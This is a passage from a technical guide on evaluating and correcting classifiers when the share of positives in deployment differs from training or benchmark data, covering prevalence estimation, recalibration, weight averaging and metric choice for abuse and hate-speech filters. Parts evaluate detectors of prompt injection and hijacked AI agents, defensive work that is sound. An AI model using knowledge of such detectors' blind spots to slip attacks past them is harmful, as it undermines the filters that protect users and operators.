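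An adapter certainly doesn't rule it out, since LoRA tuning raised Qwen3-8B's FPR on Java in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

Finetuning can also narrow what a small model does well. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, finetuned Gemma 3 1B to recognise emotions and other qualities in Polish texts, each time leaving out one of 24 labels and testing the model on it. The model tended to do worse on the unseen label than it had before finetuning, though it improved on many of the labels it was trained on.

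Finetuning can still beat prompting when a developer has labelled data from the same source as the deployment. Yousefiramandi and Cooney compared a LoRA-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with prompted frontier models on two sets of patents. Claude Opus 4.6 with five examples in the prompt gave the best prompted result, but its F1 was 3.7 points lower than the small model's on one set and 3.3 points lower on the other. Without examples, the best frontier scores were 6.3 and 9.1 points below the small model's. One task used labels such as "high" and "medium" novelty, and a model can hardly know where the annotators drew that line without seeing their decisions.

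The 3B model scored only 0.21 and 0.17 when prompted without examples. Its advantage after tuning is based on averages that exclude the runs that failed to converge, which were one of four on the first set and three of four on the second.

### Hate speech across datasets

Finetuned models can also beat prompted ones on data from other sources. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) finetuned eight decoders with 1 to 27 billion parameters on one hate-speech dataset at a time and tested them on four others. It also prompted instruction-tuned versions of the same models to say whether each text was hate speech. The table shows four of the eight models. Each cell gives the average ROC-AUC on the four unfamiliar datasets, zero-shot first and finetuned second.

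| Model | Trained on Measuring Hate Speech | Trained on HateXplain | Trained on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.77 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 / 0.89 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.80 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.79 / 0.91 | 0.80 / 0.66 | 0.76 / 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.78 / 0.89 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.86 |

The finetuned version had the higher average in 23 of the 24 combinations of eight models and three training sets. The exception was Mistral 24B trained on HateXplain, which fell from 0.92 on its own test set to 0.66 on the others.

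This is the reverse of the ranking result for prompt safety. One reason may be that the finetuned and prompted models were the same size. Another is that the datasets contain broadly the same kind of material, whereas WildJailbreak and OR-Bench contain prompts designed to mislead classifiers or test their caution. The zero-shot scores may also understate what the models can do. Girón and colleagues took the probability of "yes" after the model had written a short justification. By then, the probability may be close to 0 or 1 for most texts, which leaves little to rank them by.

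Girón and colleagues improved prompting by replacing the single question with ten narrower ones, such as whether the text targets a protected group and whether the writer endorses the hateful view or merely quotes it. A small decision tree, trained on one dataset's labels, turned the ten answers into a decision. On HateXplain, this raised Gemma 3 12B's ROC-AUC from 0.66 to an average of 0.83 across trees trained on other datasets.

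They describe this checklist as more robust than finetuning, partly because it keeps a larger share of its original ROC-AUC on new data. A classifier with a low original score can do well on this measure even if it scores worse on the new data. With Llama 3.1 8B trained on Measuring Hate Speech, the checklist kept about 110% of its original score and the finetuned model kept 99.5%, but the checklist averaged 0.82 on the four other datasets and the finetuned model averaged 0.89. The checklist had the higher average ROC-AUC on unfamiliar datasets in only 8 of the 24 cases.

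The results do not favour adapters over full finetuning, although the comparison is rough. The larger decoders used LoRA. The paper is inconsistent about the small ones, but states at one point that they were trained without adapters. If so, the fully finetuned Gemma 3 4B transferred to new datasets about as well as LoRA-tuned models several times its size. The four encoders, also fully finetuned, mostly did much worse. BERT fell from 0.87 on Measuring Hate Speech to an average of 0.74 elsewhere, while Gemma 3 4B fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. This suggests that a model's size and pretraining matter more than how many of its weights are finetuned.

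## Estimating the deployed label mix and correcting the classifier for it

A developer who knows how common positives are in live traffic can correct a classifier without retraining it. If the prevalence is unknown, unlabelled live texts may be enough to estimate it. Both the correction and the estimate assume label shift, in which only the proportions of positives and negatives change, so they can be badly wrong when the negatives themselves have changed too.

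### When the new prevalence is known

To correct the probabilities, multiply each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its share in training, then rescale the results so that they add up to one:

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,q(y)/p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,q(y')/p(y')}.$$

With two classes, this is equivalent to the earlier log-odds correction. For an abuse filter trained on balanced data and used at 5% prevalence, both corrections change a score of 0.90 to 0.32.

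The costs of errors can go into the same threshold. When a miss is $k$ times as bad as a false alarm, so that the filter should flag at corrected odds of 1 to $k$, the rule for the uncorrected score $s$ is

$$\frac{s}{1-s} \ge \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{new}}}.$$

At 5% prevalence, the threshold is 0.95 if a miss and a false positive are equally bad, and 0.79 if a miss is five times as bad. If abuse later falls to 1% of traffic and a miss is still five times as bad, the threshold rises from 0.79 to 0.95. A team that picked 0.79 by trial and error, without writing down how much worse a miss is than a false positive, would not know how far to move it.

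A rough estimate of the prevalence is often good enough. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores (means of 0 and 2), the filter made 317 errors in 2,000 messages with the balanced threshold and 81 with the correct one. If the developer set the threshold assuming that 10% of messages were abusive when the true figure was 5%, the filter would make 88 errors.

### Estimating prevalence from the error rates

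The share of live messages that the filter flags depends on the prevalence:

$$\text{share flagged} = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}.$$

If label shift holds, the TPR and FPR from the benchmark still apply, and the developer can solve for $\pi$:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

When a filter with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 flags 14% of live messages, the estimated share of positives is $(0.14 - 0.10)/0.80$, or 5%. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Researchers who estimate class shares call it adjusted classify and count. Lipton and colleagues later rediscovered it and popularized it in machine learning as black-box shift estimation, as Moreo (2025) points out in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and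 Classifier Accuracy Prediction*.

With more than two classes, the developer measures $C_{ij}$, the share of class $j$ that the classifier labels as class $i$. Each class then gives one equation,

$$\text{share labelled } i = \sum_j C_{ij}\,q(j),$$

and solving them together gives the new label mix. The method needs only the classifier's decisions, so it also works for a prompted model that writes a label and returns no score.

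The estimate can be imprecise even when the assumption holds. Suppose the developer measured the TPR and FPR on 1,000 abusive and 1,000 harmless benchmark messages and counted the flags among 2,000 live messages. The 95% interval around the 5% estimate would run from about 2% to 8%. Even with unlimited live messages, it would narrow only to about 3% to 7%, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the FPR.

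### Estimating prevalence from the scores

The second method uses the scores themselves. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed it in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), as an application of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general technique for estimating quantities that depend on unobserved data. It starts with the training prevalence as its estimate, $\pi^{(0)} = \pi_{\text{train}}$, and repeats two steps. The first corrects the score $s_i$ of every live text for the current estimate:

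$$s_i^{(t)} = \frac{s_i\,\dfrac{\pi^{(t)}}{\pi_{\text{train}}}}{s_i\,\dfrac{\pi^{(t)}}{\pi_{\text{train}}} + (1-s_i)\,\dfrac{1-\pi^{(t)}}{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}}.$$

The second takes the average of the $n$ corrected scores as the new estimate:

$$\pi^{(t+1)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{(t)}.$$

Suppose the abuse filter gives a score of 0.9 to every message it flags and 0.1 to every other message, and that these scores are calibrated on the balanced benchmark. The filter again flags 14% of live messages. In the first round the estimated prevalence is still 0.5, so the scores do not change, and their average is $0.14 \times 0.9 + 0.86 \times 0.1 = 0.212$. In the second round, using 0.212 as the prevalence lowers the 0.9 scores to 0.71 and the 0.1 scores to 0.03, and the average falls to 0.124. The next two estimates are 0.092 and 0.076, and the estimate eventually settles at 0.05.

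The error rates give the same answer, because a filter with only two possible scores provides no more information than its flags. When scores are graded, EM can also use the difference between a message scored 0.55 and one scored 0.99.

Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with two equally common classes. They trained a small neural network on 1,000 cases and applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases with different label mixes. The table shows averages over ten runs.

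| True share of the class | EM estimate | Error-rate estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected with EM | Accuracy, corrected with the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

EM's estimates were more accurate at the shifted mixes, but the comparison may be unfair to the other method because Saerens and colleagues measured the error rates on the training set, where a network usually makes fewer mistakes than on new data. If the network made no training errors, the formula would return the share of cases the network assigned to the class. With an error rate of about 10% on new cases, that share would be 18% when the true share is 10%, almost the same as the estimate in the table. Error rates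 from held-out data would avoid this problem.

EM, however, relies on calibrated scores. Suppose the filter is overconfident, with log-odds twice as large as they should be, so the two scores are 0.988 and 0.012. It flags the same messages as before, and the error-rate method still gives 5%. EM gives 13%, because the scores imply that the filter is almost never wrong and that nearly all of the flagged messages are abusive.

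### When the false-positive rate has changed

Both methods treat any change in the number of flags as a change in the label mix. If the negatives have changed, the methods give the wrong prevalence, and the correction can make the classifier worse. In the next table, the true prevalence stays at 5% and the TPR at 0.9, while the FPR on live messages varies. The developer still believes that the FPR is 10%.

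| | Live FPR 10% | Live FPR 18% | Live FPR 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 14% | 21.6% | 8.3% |
| Estimated prevalence | 5% | 14.5% | below zero |
| Corrected score of a flagged message | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Share of flagged messages that are abusive | 32% | 21% | 54% |

In the middle column, heated but harmless arguments have become more common, and the filter flags more harmless messages. The estimated prevalence is nearly three times the true value of 5%. The corrected score of 0.60 is above 0.5, so the filter keeps flagging these messages, although only about one in five is abusive. Correcting with the true prevalence would have lowered the score to 0.32 and stopped the false alarms.

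The last column could describe a benchmark whose builders chose unusually difficult negatives. The error-rate formula gives a negative estimate there, while EM's estimate moves towards zero, and after correction the filter flags nothing. In the other two columns, EM with the two-valued scores gives the same estimate as the error-rate formula, so agreement between the methods isn't evidence that either is right.

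Saerens and colleagues also offer a statistical test for whether the label mix has changed. In their experiment, it was significant in all ten runs at every shifted mix and in none when the mix stayed the same. But the test also assumes that the cases within each class have not changed, so new kinds of negatives could make it significant even if positives are as common as before.

Graded scores allow a partial check on whether only the label mix has changed. Distribution matching, a family of methods that Moreo describes, mixes the benchmark score histograms for positives and negatives in the proportion that best fits the live scores. If even the best mixture fits badly, something other than the label mix has probably changed. A good fit is weaker evidence that nothing else has changed, because new negatives that score high can look just like additional positives.

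### Measuring very rare violations

The FPR matters most when positives are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating its policies. A language model labels a daily sample of tens of thousands of items. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 0.1%, the measured prevalence would be 0.19%, and about half of the measured positives would be false.

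The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects this to the true 0.1% if the FPR is known exactly. If the FPR had risen to 0.2% without anyone noticing, the measured prevalence would be 0.29%, and the formula would correct it only to 0.21%, about twice the true value. Measuring an FPR of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 96,000 labelled negatives.

Dobi and colleagues deal with a changing FPR by having people check a random part of the same daily sample, which gives current error rates rather than old benchmark ones. They weight these rates by views because widely seen items may be harder to label. They usually report the uncorrected prevalence and apply the formula only when the FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the labelling bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect. If the measured prevalence suddenly rises, they relabel the same items and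 send the positives that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting the rise as real.

Changing the model or prompt also means re-estimating the error rates. On an expert-labelled test set for one policy, GPT-5.4's FPR was 2.7 percentage points below a single human reviewer's in one configuration and 2.3 points above it in another. Such test sets may be harder than ordinary content, so the gap between configurations could be smaller on live items, but even a small fraction of it would exceed a prevalence of 0.1%.

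A labelled random sample avoids most of these problems because it does not depend on a classifier's old error rates. When positives are rare, however, most of the labelled items are negative. Pinterest therefore samples items more often if they have many views or a high score from a separate risk model, then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. For three policies, this gave 6 to 11 times as many positives as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, making the risk model much worse widened the confidence interval by 63% but left the estimate almost unbiased. Errors by the labeller, whether a person or a language model, still affect the result.

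### How well correction works on real models

The EM formula needs a training prior, which a zero-shot model doesn't have. Iqbal and colleagues instead used the model's implicit prior, which they measured on unlabelled texts with the original label mix. In their resampling experiments, this lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech. On the other three datasets, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. EM hardly changed Jev's calibration error when the label mix stayed the same, so it seems to correct for the shift but leave the model's original errors in place.

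Those original errors were much larger. On hate speech, EM lowered Jev's average calibration error under shift from 0.271 to 0.254. Recalibrating Jev on 1,921 labelled examples before running EM lowered the error to 0.071. The recalibration divides the log-probabilities by one constant and adds a separate constant for each class, all chosen to best fit the labelled data. With the division alone, called temperature scaling, calibration error grew more under shift than it did with the raw scores in 31 of 35 combinations of model and dataset.

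Starting EM from the true class shares instead of the model's biased average raised the calibration error of every zero-shot model on both datasets. Suppose a prompted filter's scores average 0.20 on traffic with 5% abuse. If EM starts from 5%, the higher average leads it to estimate that abuse has increased, even though nothing has changed. Starting from 20% leaves the scores unchanged, but the resulting estimate is no longer a dependable measure of the true prevalence.

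EM also cannot raise a label's probability if it is exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. Jev's API rounds probabilities to two decimals and gave the correct label a probability of zero on 0.4% to 7% of test cases, depending on the dataset.

The labels needed for recalibration might be more useful for training. Recalibration makes a model's probabilities more trustworthy but does little to help it distinguish hate speech from other posts. On hate speech, a DeBERTa encoder finetuned on 250 examples had a higher macro-F1 than Jev, although Iqbal and colleagues chose the encoder's settings using the labelled development set, which was larger than the training set.

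Moreo compared a wider range of methods for calibration and for quantification, which means estimating the prevalence of each class in unlabelled data. The two problems are closely related because calibrated scores average to the prevalence, and a perfect prevalence estimator would give calibrated probabilities if applied to each group of texts with the same score.

To simulate label shift, Moreo resampled ten tabular datasets to random label mixes. With logistic regression, whose scores are usually fairly well calibrated, EM had a lower calibration error on eight of the ten datasets than Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a curve to held-out data and doesn't adjust for shift. On one dataset where only 2.1% of cases were positive, the error fell from 14.0 to 1.0 on Moreo's scale. With naive Bayes, whose scores are known to be poorly calibrated, EM helped on several datasets, but on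 another the error rose from 11.8 to 35.1.

Moreo also tested language models when the texts changed but the label mix did not. Moreo trained classification heads on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa to judge the sentiment of reviews from one source, then replaced a growing share of the test reviews with reviews from another. None of the four specialised calibration methods had a better average rank than Platt scaling. EM did poorly compared with other methods, which Moreo suggests is because it assumes label shift. A developer who applies EM after every drop in performance may therefore be correcting for a change in prevalence that did not occur.

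### Matching a known label mix without a training prior

*OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different correction for zero-shot models. It takes a batch of texts and an estimate of their label mix, then chooses the labels with the highest total log-probability for which the number in each class matches the estimate. Suppose the estimate for a batch of two texts is one text per label, and the model gives the second label a probability of 0.6 for one text and 0.9 for the other. Ordinary classification would give both texts the second label, but OTTER would give the first label to the text scored 0.6.

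With two classes, this amounts to sorting the texts by score and flagging the top share. A filter for traffic with 5% abuse would flag the highest-scoring 5% of messages. The method does not require the model's prior, because the prior adds the same constant to every text's log-odds and so does not change their order.

Shin and colleagues tested it on text with zero-shot BERT models. The last column uses a label mix they estimated from the error rates, with ten labelled examples per class.

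| Dataset | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, true label mix | Accuracy, estimated label mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 74% | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 48% | 81.4% | 55.8% |
| GenderBias | 84% | 91.9% | 87.8% |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 31% | 34.3% | 35.2% |

Correcting the classifier with the true label mix raised accuracy by an average of 15.5 points, but using the estimated mix gave only about half that gain. On toxic comments, the gain was 33 points with the true mix and under 8 with the estimate. Accuracy can also make this method look better than it is when positives are rare. If 5% of messages are abusive, a program that flags a random 5% is 90.5% accurate, although only one in twenty of its flags is correct.

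When the classes overlap, OTTER does not always make the same decisions as the best possible classifier, even with calibrated scores and the true label mix, although Shin and colleagues state that it does. In the example with normally distributed scores, flagging the top 5% of 2,000 messages catches 52 of the 100 abusive ones and makes 96 errors (48 false alarms and 48 misses). The threshold that minimises errors flags only 45 messages and makes 81 errors. Setting the over-prediction ratio to 1 therefore does not generally minimise errors, but it is a reasonable goal if moderators have time to read a fixed number of messages.

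OTTER also needs a whole batch before it can label anything, and it would flag the same number of messages even if abuse rose unnoticed. Shin and colleagues offer a version that labels texts one at a time, using one weight per class learned from an unlabelled batch. They report that it improved accuracy on nine of 17 image datasets and reduced it on the other eight.

### Remedies for changed negatives

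When the classifier relies on the wrong features, the most direct remedy is to train it on negatives from the deployment. In the earlier prompt-injection example, the word "ignore" raised the filter's log-odds by 5.7, but the correct increase for the programming assistant was 1.8. If the developers add 500 harmless programming requests containing the word to the training data, the data support an increase of only 1.8.

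The added examples have to resemble the live negatives, since Shire and Kim's look-alikes fixed errors only on prompts of the same style. A random sample of live traffic is a good source, because nearly all of it is negative when positives are rare. Adding many negatives also changes the training prior. If the developers double the data by adding 20,000 harmless requests, the share of attacks falls from 50% to 25%, and any later correction has to use 25% as the training prior.

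Another remedy is to combine the finetuned model with the model it came from. In the method that Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2021, called WiSE-FT, the developer averages the two sets of weights:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{finetuned}}.$$

Without better information, the recommended value is $\lambda = 0.5$. Averaging two unrelated networks usually produces a useless model, but here the finetuned model started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stayed high along the straight line between them. On six sets of image tests, including satellite pictures and wildlife photographs, the averaged model was 1.7 to 23.2 percentage points more accurate than the finetuned model on shifted data. Its accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points on the kind of data used for finetuning.

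For a LoRA-tuned language model, multiplying the adapter's update by 0.5 gives the same average, halfway between the original and tuned weights. The original model must already be able to do the task, so a model with a newly added classification head is a poor candidate. The image results may not carry over to language models, and they concern accuracy rather than false positives. Averaging is unlikely to help much if the original model already flags most negatives, as Qwen3-8B did on Java.

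Averaging can also hurt rare classes. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023) report in *Generalized Logit Adjustment* that WiSE-FT improved a CLIP image model's overall accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by 0.5 points. For the third of the classes that they estimated to be rarest in pretraining, it lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. They propose to add the outputs of the two models after removing the label prior from each, which raised accuracy on those classes by 1.5 points. With two classes and a known deployment prevalence, the combined log-odds would be

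$$s = \left(s_{\text{ft}} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}\right) + \left(s_{\text{zs}} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{zs}}}{1-\pi_{\text{zs}}}\right) + \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}}.$$

The zero-shot prior $\pi_{\text{zs}}$ is unknown, but Zhu and colleagues show how to estimate it from labelled examples of each class. If the model's average score is $m_1$ on positives and $m_0$ on negatives, the estimate is the prevalence at which its overall average would be correct:

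$$\pi_{\text{zs}} = \frac{m_0}{1 - m_1 + m_0}.$$

For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Visa's transactions, with averages of 0.92 and 0.83, this gives 91%. For GPT-6 Astra, with averages of 0.26 and 0.09, it gives 11%. Both calculations assume the scores would be calibrated at that prevalence, which they may not be. Adding the two models' log-odds also counts evidence twice when both rely on the same features, as two versions of one model often will. The combined score can then be overconfident and need recalibration on labelled data.

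### Choosing a remedy

The choice starts with labeling a random sample of live texts, including those the classifier did not flag. If the sample has 1,000 texts and 5% are positive, it measures an FPR of 10% to within about 2 percentage points.

| Result on the labelled live sample | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The FPR matches the benchmark's, but precision is lower | Positives are rarer | Rescale the scores or raise the threshold for the new prevalence and the costs of errors |
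| The FPR is high on the benchmark too, but the ranking is good | A training prior, or a prompted model's lean towards "positive" | Recalibrate on labelled data; for a prompted model, also compare instructions |
| The FPR is higher than on the benchmark, but the ranking is still good | New negatives with higher scores | Set a new threshold using labelled live texts, without relying on the old error rates |
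| The FPR is higher than on the benchmark and the ranking is poor | Learned shortcuts, or negatives that the model cannot recognise | Train on live negatives or with written reasons, try weight averaging, or change the model; then set a new threshold |

If precision is too low at every threshold with acceptable recall, the model does not separate the classes well enough at such a low prevalence, and people will have to review its flags. The developer has to measure the error rates again after any retraining or change of instruction. As long as the FPR and TPR then stay the same, estimates from unlabelled data can track the prevalence between labelled samples.

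## Testing a classifier when the benchmark's balance differs from deployment

A developer can measure how well a deployed classifier works by labelling a sample of live traffic. Before deployment, the developer often has to choose between classifiers using a benchmark with a far higher proportion of positives than live traffic. The choice of metric can then affect which classifier looks better.

### Measures that change with prevalence

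The table shows how the common measures behave under pure label shift, when the TPR and FPR stay the same.

| Measure | Changes with prevalence? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Whether the errors are false alarms or misses |
| Precision | Yes | Missed positives |
| F1 | Yes | Negatives that the classifier correctly passes |
| Average precision | Yes | Results at the threshold in use |
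| TPR | No | False positives |
| FPR | No | Missed positives, and how many negatives there are |
| Balanced accuracy | No | How far negatives outnumber positives |
| ROC-AUC | No | Results at the threshold in use |

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) demonstrates most of these patterns on constructed examples. It adds that F1 changes when the two class names are swapped. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, is unaffected by the swap but still changes with prevalence. Average precision is hard to compare across datasets because a random ranking's score is about equal to the prevalence. A score of 10% is therefore very poor on balanced data but well above chance when 0.5% of cases are positive.

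*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) argues for ROC-AUC, and its simulations show precision and F1 rising with prevalence. A measure that ignores prevalence is useful for comparing results from datasets with different label mixes, but a developer can't use it to predict the number of false alarms. At 5% prevalence, there are 19 negatives for every positive. Raising the FPR by one point therefore adds 19 times as many errors as lowering the TPR by one point, but balanced accuracy counts the two changes as equal.

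### A ranking that reverses

Suppose a developer compares two abuse filters on a balanced benchmark and then uses one where 5% of messages are abusive.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.89 |
| F1 at 50% prevalence | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| F1 at 5% prevalence | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Precision at 5% prevalence | 33% | 68% |

Model A has the higher F1 on the benchmark but the lower F1 in deployment, although neither model has changed. The F1 ranking switches at a prevalence of about 29%. Model A has the higher balanced accuracy at every prevalence.

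F1 doesn't determine which filter to use, even when it is computed at the deployment prevalence. In a sample of 2,000 live messages, 100 of which are abusive, model A catches 95 abusive messages and flags 190 harmless ones, while model B catches 80 and flags 38. Model A catches 15 more abusive messages but also raises 152 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

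The two filters might be the same model at two thresholds. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal variance, both filters' error rates are consistent with class means about 2.9 standard deviations apart, which gives a ROC-AUC of 0.98. A developer choosing between the filters would then be choosing only a threshold, without realising it. To compare the models, the developer should first set each one's threshold for the expected prevalence and how much each type of error matters.

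*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends balanced accuracy for a different task, choosing a judge, which is a classifier that estimates how often AI models' responses have some property, such as a safety violation. By the earlier formula for the share of cases flagged, the gap between two AI models' flagged shares is the difference in their true violation rates times $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$. A judge with higher balanced accuracy therefore shows a larger gap. But a high FPR also adds sampling noise. Near 5% prevalence, model A as a judge would need almost twice as many responses as model B to detect the same small difference, despite its higher balanced accuracy.

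### Reweighting a balanced test

Developers can calculate what a balanced test would show at another prevalence by giving each case a weight:

$$w_{\text{positive}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{test}}}, \qquad w_{\text{negative}} = \frac{1-\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{test}}}.$$

The original abuse filter had 900 true positives and 100 false positives on its balanced benchmark. At 5% prevalence, positives get a weight of 0.1 and negatives a weight of 1.9, so the counts become 90 and 190, and precision falls from 90% to 32%. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends this adjustment because researchers often keep every rare positive and discard many negatives, which makes the unadjusted precision too high. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) suggests a similar correction in the other direction, recalculating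 precision as if all classes were equally common so that the result doesn't depend on one dataset's label mix.

Every negative gets the same weight, so the result is right only if the benchmark's mix of negatives resembles the mix in deployment. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.879 and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. At 2% prevalence, its precision was 11.7% when all the negatives were ordinary harmless cases, 7.6% when 27% of them were hard, and 3.9% when all of them were hard. If it did catch 80% of attacks, these figures imply FPRs of about 12%, 20% and 40%.

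A developer who knows the shares of ordinary and hard negatives in live traffic can weight the two groups separately. Weighting cannot make up for a kind of negative that the benchmark lacks.

Weighting also uses the data better than discarding positives until the test set matches deployment prevalence. An earlier version of the agent study discarded positives, and its confidence interval for the same detector at 2% prevalence was 2.46 times as wide as with weighting.

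### A representative day of Twitter

A test on a random sample of real traffic needs no reweighting, because the sample's positives and negatives come from the deployment itself, in roughly their real proportions. Tonneau and colleagues, for example, labelled a random sample of tweets called HateDay. Across the models, languages and countries they studied, average precision was 9.4% on HateDay, compared with 40% on academic hate-speech datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of test cases for known difficulties.

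Part of the drop is due to the rarity of hate speech. A random ranking would score about 0.7% on HateDay, so the detectors did much better than chance. But the negatives were also hard to distinguish from hate speech. Offensive tweets, which contain insults or swearing but do not attack a group, were 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese. They made up an average of 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample of 20,000.

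Perspective's results fit this account. Its average precision fell only from 40.1% to 37.7% in French, but from 30.9% to 14.5% in Portuguese. Comparing two languages is weak evidence, though, because their academic datasets also differ. Other high-scoring tweets quoted someone else's hate speech, or were replies that couldn't be judged as hateful or not without the rest of the conversation.

The positives also differed from those in the academic data. In German, for example, 66% of the hate speech was political, which academic datasets under-represent in most of the languages and countries studied. Detectors did better where the targets of hate speech in academic datasets matched those on Twitter more closely (a correlation of 0.76), but performance did not correlate significantly with the amount of labelled data. Tonneau and colleagues do not estimate how much of the drop came from the rarity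 of hate speech, how much from new negatives and how much from new positives.

Trained detectors generally beat prompted ones, but the scoring method may have put the prompted models at a disadvantage. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model about a tweet three times and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score. This allows only four possible scores, so many tweets tie and it is hard to separate the few hateful ones from the rest. Using the probabilities the model assigned to the label words would have given a finer ranking.

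To catch more than 80% of hate speech with these detectors, people would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, or about 5.1 million a day in English. At the average prevalence, they would read about 18 tweets for each hateful one. Reviewing 1% of tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of the hate speech in most languages and countries.

A random sample's main weakness is that it contains few positives. The 20,000 tweets from Kenya included only 31 hateful ones, so the 95% interval around Perspective's average precision there runs from about 3% to 15%. Developers can measure the TPR more precisely by adding positives from other sources, as long as they resemble those found in deployment.

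### How many negatives a test needs

When positives are rare, even a small FPR matters, and measuring a small FPR takes many negatives. If the true FPR is $f$ and the test has $n$ independent negatives, the chance of seeing no false positives is $(1-f)^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a test on $n$ negatives produces no false positives, it shows with 95% confidence that the FPR is below about $3/n$. Showing that the FPR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 negatives with no false positives, 4,700 with one, and 6,300 with two.

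A classifier that produces no false positives on a balanced benchmark can still have low precision when positives are rare in deployment. If the benchmark has 1,000 negatives, the FPR could still be as high as 0.3%. If one live case in 1,000 is positive and the TPR is 90%, precision could then be as low as 23%. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) warns that errors from limited test data are often large enough to matter when classes are heavily imbalanced.

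A developer should also plan for more negatives than the minimum. A filter with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no false positives on 3,000 negatives.

The rule assumes that the negatives are independent. If a language model wrote 3,000 harmless prompts from 30 templates, a filter may well pass or flag every prompt from the same template, so the test provides much less information than 3,000 independent prompts would. Resampling whole templates instead of single prompts gives a more realistic confidence interval.

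Wrong labels can also distort a low FPR. If one in 500 supposed negatives is really positive, a filter that makes no errors will appear to have an FPR of 0.2%, so someone should reread the negatives it flags. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest found that content their labelling model wrongly marked as a violation was usually borderline under the policy and rarely plainly harmless. An expert needs to judge such cases.

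### Detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate

Another way to compare detectors is to fix an acceptable false positive rate (FPR) and measure how many positives each one catches. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) did this for prompt-injection filters. They set each filter's threshold to give an FPR of 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% or 0.05% on a test set of about 24,000 prompts, which included requests from ordinary chatbot use and from applications. They also finetuned their own filters, using LoRA for the Llama models and full finetuning for the smaller models.

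| Filter | ROC-AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| Li and Liu's filter | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-small | 0.942 | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

ROC-AUC was a poor guide to these detection rates because most of the area under a ROC curve comes from false-positive rates that no operator would accept. The smallest PromptShield model had a higher ROC-AUC than both PromptGuard and Li and Liu's filter but caught fewer attacks than either at a false-positive rate of 1%.

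If attacks were very rare, most alarms would be false even with the best filter. With one attack per 1,000 prompts, the Llama model's precision at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be about 40%, and PromptGuard's would be 9%.

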